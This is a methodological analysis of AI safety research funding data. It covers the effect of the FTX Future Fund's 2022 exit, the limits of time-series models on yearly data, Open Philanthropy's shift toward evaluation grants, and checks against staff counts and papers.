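Spreading each grant over its duration is the right way to measure the resources researchers had in a given year, but it can mislead as a measure of funders' interest. If a funder makes a four-year grant in 2022 and then abandons the topic, the spread series shows steady support through 2025. Dating each grant by when the funder decided to make it measures interest better, provided that the comparison uses averages over several years.

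Counting only the money that recipients kept reduces the effect of a one-year funder's exit but does not remove it. Suppose that the one-year funder in the example paid only $4 million of its $6 million for A, or that a bankruptcy estate recovered the other $2 million. A's total for 2022 would drop to $14 million, and the fall to 2023 would shrink from 25% to 14%, but that funder's exit would still be the cause. This method also leaves out evidence of what funders wanted to support, since a repaid grant shows that as well as any other grant does. It is impractical for comparing topics anyway, because ARC's is the only one of the Future Fund's identified alignment research grants whose outcome is known.

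Shares of funding ignore the size of the overall total, but they still show the break unless the one-year funder divided its money among topics in the same proportions as everyone else. In the example, A's share goes from 50% to 59% and back to 50%. Shares also introduce changes of their own, because growth in one topic's funding lowers the other topics' shares even if their funding stays the same.

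Counting grants instead of dollars makes the 2022 problem worse. By June, the Future Fund had made 76 AI grants, compared with 21 that Open Philanthropy dated to the first half of the year. The Fund gave only about half as much money as Open Philanthropy, so a series of grant counts would have a larger spike in 2022 than a series of dollars, followed by a larger drop.

Grant counts can still help check whether a single grant caused a change within one continuing funder. In the 2017 human rights data, Human Rights Funders Network and Candid found that money for grassroots organising fell 57% while the number of grants mentioning "movement building" rose 80%. Someone looking only at the dollar totals would have concluded that funders were abandoning the work.

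Since no correction handles everything, it is better to report a range. The most that continuing funders could normally spend on replacing lost grants is what the departed funder gave. In the example, that is $6 million for A and $1 million for B. Subtracting nothing or the full amount from the 2023 figures gives these limits:

| Topic | All lost grants replaced | No lost grants replaced |
|---|---|---|
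| A | −40% | +20% |
| B | +10% | +20% |

B's range includes only growth, while A's includes both growth and decline. Reporting these ranges is more informative than giving a single corrected figure for each topic. The upper limits may be too high, because the one-year funder may have paid in 2022 for projects that continuing funders would otherwise have supported. If it paid for $1 million of such projects in A, the continuing funders' starting point should be $11 million, and the upper limit for A's growth falls from 20% to 9%.

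### Why a statistical model adds little to yearly data

Interrupted time series analysis is a standard way to estimate the effect of a sudden event. The analyst fits a trend to the data before the event, extends it past the event, and measures how far the later data depart from it. A common version is

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 X_t + \beta_3 T X_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $T$ is the time from the event, and $X_t$ is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The earlier trend is $\beta_1$, the immediate jump is $\beta_2$, the change in the trend is $\beta_3$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random variation.

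van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens (2024), in *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, explain that this model needs at least two points on each side, because nobody can draw a slope through one. With exactly two on each side, it has four unknowns and four data points. It then fits perfectly whatever the data are, and there is nothing left over from which to estimate the error. The rules of thumb they cite call for at least 6, 8 or 12 points on each side. Yearly AI safety data from 2016 to 2025 provide six before 2022 and three after.

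They also show that the method can be very unreliable with few time points. They applied it to maths scores from more than 42,000 Dutch pupils before and after the Covid-19 school closures. The basic model estimated that the closures lowered one group's rate of learning by 7.3 points a year. Adding a separate effect for the second lockdown reduced the estimated drop to 1.5 points. When the model instead allowed learning to slow as children grew older, it estimated a gain of 24.8 points, and with both changes it estimated a gain of 38.5. The estimates varied this much despite the large number of pupils because there were only three test dates after the first lockdown.

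The Dutch data had only one test date between the two lockdowns, so van Leeuwen and colleagues could not estimate a separate trend for that period. Yearly funding data have the same problem because the Future Fund launched in February 2022 and collapsed that November, so a yearly series has a single point for both events.

A simpler option is to fit one trend through all the years and add a dummy variable that equals 1 in 2022 and 0 in every other year. This amounts to dropping 2022 from the trend rather than correcting it for the Future Fund. *Some Consequences of Including Impulse-Indicator Dummy Variables in Econometric Models* (Giles, 2022) examines this general property of dummies for a single observation. Ordinary regression picks the line with the smallest squared errors, and the dummy can take whatever value makes the 2022 error zero, so 2022 has no influence on the line. The dummy's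 coefficient is the gap between the 2022 figure and the line through the other years.

In the invented example, a line through 2021 and 2023 passes through $10 million in 2022 for both topics. The dummy's coefficient is therefore $6 million for A and $1 million for B, which is what the one-year funder gave. The match is exact only because the continuing funders' giving rose in a straight line.

Fitting a line to the main funders' actual yearly totals from 2016 to 2024, with a dummy variable for 2022, gives an estimate for that year of about $49 million above the trend. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −$18 million to $116 million. McAleese's estimate of $32 million for the Future Fund is well within that range, but the range also includes zero. The Fund's own grant list is far better evidence of what it added than any model of the yearly totals.

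### Separating the collapse from ChatGPT

ChatGPT came out 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. An interrupted time series attributes any change at the break to the event under study, and van Leeuwen and colleagues warn that it can't rule out other events at about the same time. Monthly data would provide more points but still wouldn't separate the two events, because funders often take months to decide on a grant and the effects of both would appear at about the same time.

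Comparing topics that the Future Fund supported with topics that it didn't can help here too, if the comparison also allows for how closely each topic is connected to chatbots:

| | Little direct connection to chatbots | Close connection to chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Future Fund money on the list | Theory | AI-assisted supervision, deception |
| No Future Fund money on the list | Some robotics safety | Interpretability, tests of dangerous capabilities |

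If funders were replacing lost FTX grants, support for theory should have grown faster than support for interpretability. Interpretability should have grown faster if they were responding to ChatGPT. A rise in supervision or deception research would fit both explanations.

This is a form of difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. It is a weak test here. Most of the listed theory money was one grant to Lionel Levine, and interpretability could have grown because the research itself was going well.

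### Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants for evaluations

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* reports that Open Philanthropy had made $28 million in technical AI safety grants in 2024, and that 68% of this was for evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI models can do. In the Future Fund's 2022 list, AI-assisted supervision came first with 58% of the money sorted by topic, and evaluations were not a topic. These figures come from different funders, so the difference does not by itself show that alignment funders moved from supervision to evaluations.

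The two percentages are hard to compare because they cover different funders' grants, two years apart. The 2022 figure covers 12 grants from a fund that no longer exists, and more than half of that money was for Ought. It includes only research on a named alignment problem, whereas the 2024 analysis includes everything except policy, even forecasting and training. The 2024 analysis was done in a few hours, with most grants sorted by name alone, and came with a warning that it definitely contained errors.

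Differences in how the grants were sorted can't explain the whole gap. The Future Fund's contests on inverse scaling, Minecraft agents and trojan detection could all count as benchmarks, and together they received $455,000, or 5% of the sorted money. Even if every listed AI grant for policy, forecasting, outreach or unspecified research also counted as evaluations, evaluations would make up only about a fifth of the listed AI total. Evaluations therefore made up a much larger share of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants than of the Future Fund's listed grants. This difference between two funders isn't evidence that either changed its priorities.

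Comparing Open Philanthropy's own grants across years is more informative. In the analysis, its technical grants other than evaluations total $62.1 million in 2022. The funder's database lists about $72 million in AI grants of every kind for that year, which leaves at most about $10 million for evaluations and policy together. Evaluations thus received no more than 14% of the 2022 money. The rise in their share to 68% can't be an arithmetic result of the Future Fund's grants dropping out of the data, because these figures cover only Open Philanthropy.

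The size of the rise is less certain. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reports that Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024 and spent roughly $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents, which makes the benchmarks' share about half. If the definitions match, the analysis found about $19 million of the $25 million for benchmarks but only $9 million of the $25 million for everything else. Gaps in a database can therefore distort a topic's share as well as the total.

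The reported collapse in other technical work depends on the same gaps. The analysis has it falling from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. The projection is consistent with ten months of data scaled up to twelve, with no allowance for grants that Open Philanthropy had made but not yet published. The 2022 figure also almost certainly includes the $13.3 million grant to MIT for research on computing trends, since there is no room for it in the remaining $10 million. The table applies the corrections one after another:

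| Calculation | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $62.1M | $10.8M | −83% |
| Remove the MIT grant | $48.8M | $10.8M | −78% |
| Also use Berger's figures for 2024 | $48.8M | $25M | −49% |
| Also remove two possible replacements for FTX money | $42.4M | $25M | −41% |

The last row excludes Open Philanthropy's November 2022 grants to ARC and the Center for AI Safety, assuming that the analysis classified neither as evaluations funding. Berger's figures may also exclude training grants that the analysis includes. Funding for other technical work falls in every row, so the fall is probably real, but it may have been half as large as the analysis reported.

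The timing of the drop in spending doesn't fit the FTX collapse well. Published figures show a drop of $18.7 million from 2022 to 2023 and a larger one of $32.6 million from 2023 to 2024. Berger attributes the slow spending to Open Philanthropy's trouble hiring senior staff and its disappointment with the results of its earlier technical grants, though he now thinks the spending was too slow. The disappointment is evidence of how the funder viewed technical safety in general, not any one topic.

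Evaluation funding also grew for a specific reason, as most of the 2024 evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks. In a call for work on capability evaluations, Open Philanthropy said that governments and others needed reliable measurements and that it worried existing methods weren't mature enough. The grants therefore reflected a judgement about what was needed, but a call produces a burst of grants in one year, much as the Future Fund's open call did.

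Priorities changed in 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical research that year covers adversarial machine learning, misbehaviour in language models, model transparency and other areas. Berger expected it to distribute at least $40 million, more than the $28 million in the 2024 analysis. A comparison that ended in 2025 could make evaluations look like a topic in decline, so ending one in 2024 is nearly as risky as starting one in 2022.

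Berger also calls the grants database an "increasingly inaccurate picture" of Open Philanthropy's work, because it generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15% of the funds Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, across all causes. If they favour particular alignment topics, later comparisons based on the database will not reflect that preference.

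### Checking grants against headcounts

The number of people working on a topic should be less sensitive than grant totals to how one donor records its grants. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that AI safety had the equivalent of 400 full-time workers in 2022, including 300 in technical research, and about 1,100 by 2025, including 600 in technical research. Technical staff doubled during a period when the main funders' grants fell and then stayed flat for two years, which is good evidence that the field did not shrink when the Future Fund exited.

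The count is much less useful for dating changes in individual topics, because its table gives only a founding year and a 2025 staff figure for each organisation. A chart based on the table assumes that every organisation has had its 2025 staff since it was founded. Adding up the organisations founded by 2022 gives 386 technical staff for that year, well above the 300 estimated at the time. The chart also leaves out staff changes within existing organisations, so any change it shows after 2022 comes from organisations opening or closing.

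Evaluations are a clear example of this effect. The category includes 31 people at METR, 19 at Apollo Research and 50 on the technical side of the UK's AI Security Institute. All three groups are listed as founded in 2023, so the topic jumps from nobody in 2022 to 100 people in 2023. But METR grew out of a team at ARC that was already testing models, and the institute can't have had all 50 people on its first day. The jump still supports the view that evaluations grew after 2022. Philanthropic grants are also an incomplete measure, since half of those 100 people worked for a government.

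Sorting whole organisations by topic causes further errors. The table counts all 40 of Anthropic's safety staff under interpretability, where they make up a third of the 122 people, and Google DeepMind's 30 under miscellaneous research. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that the center had 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and thought the count missed many academics who work on safety outside safety organisations.

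Changes in counting rules can also look like growth in headcounts. The discussion of *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) includes a conservative figure of 5 people for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The 2025 table lists 25. Someone who works there commented that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work, or about 6 people. On that estimate, nearly all of the centre's apparent growth came from counting more kinds of work.

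Hiring follows funding with a delay. A laboratory that won a grant in spring 2022 might not have filled the funded post until 2023, and someone hired on a two-year contract would still be there in 2025. An increase in the number of people working on a topic in 2023 could therefore be a late effect of the Future Fund's money, even though the Fund had closed by then.

### Checking grants against papers

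Papers take even longer to appear. The inverse scaling and Minecraft contests were short projects that received Future Fund money in 2022, and the papers describing their results came out in 2023. A three-year university grant from 2022 could produce papers until 2025 or later, so the Future Fund's effect on paper counts would be spread over the same years when ChatGPT drew many more researchers to language models.

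Paper counts are therefore no better than grants at separating the two events, but they do cover work that needs no grants, such as research inside AI companies. If the number of papers on a topic kept growing while its grants fell, researchers probably hadn't lost interest, though companies may have been doing more of the work. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found that interpretability had far more research attention than its grants would predict. Company research is probably part of the reason.

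Individual papers can be more useful than totals because researchers usually thank their funders. If they thank the Future Fund, that is evidence that at least some of the grant arrived. Checking the later papers by the Fund's 12 sorted grantees would take a few days at most and could settle some of the doubts the Fund's list leaves about which grants went unpaid.

Comparing grants, staff and papers also requires sorting them under the same topic headings. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) is a reasonable starting point because it lists active research agendas and the people working on them. Its compilers spent only about an hour on each entry. They had hoped to show funders what had already received money and how much, but found that this "proves to be hard".
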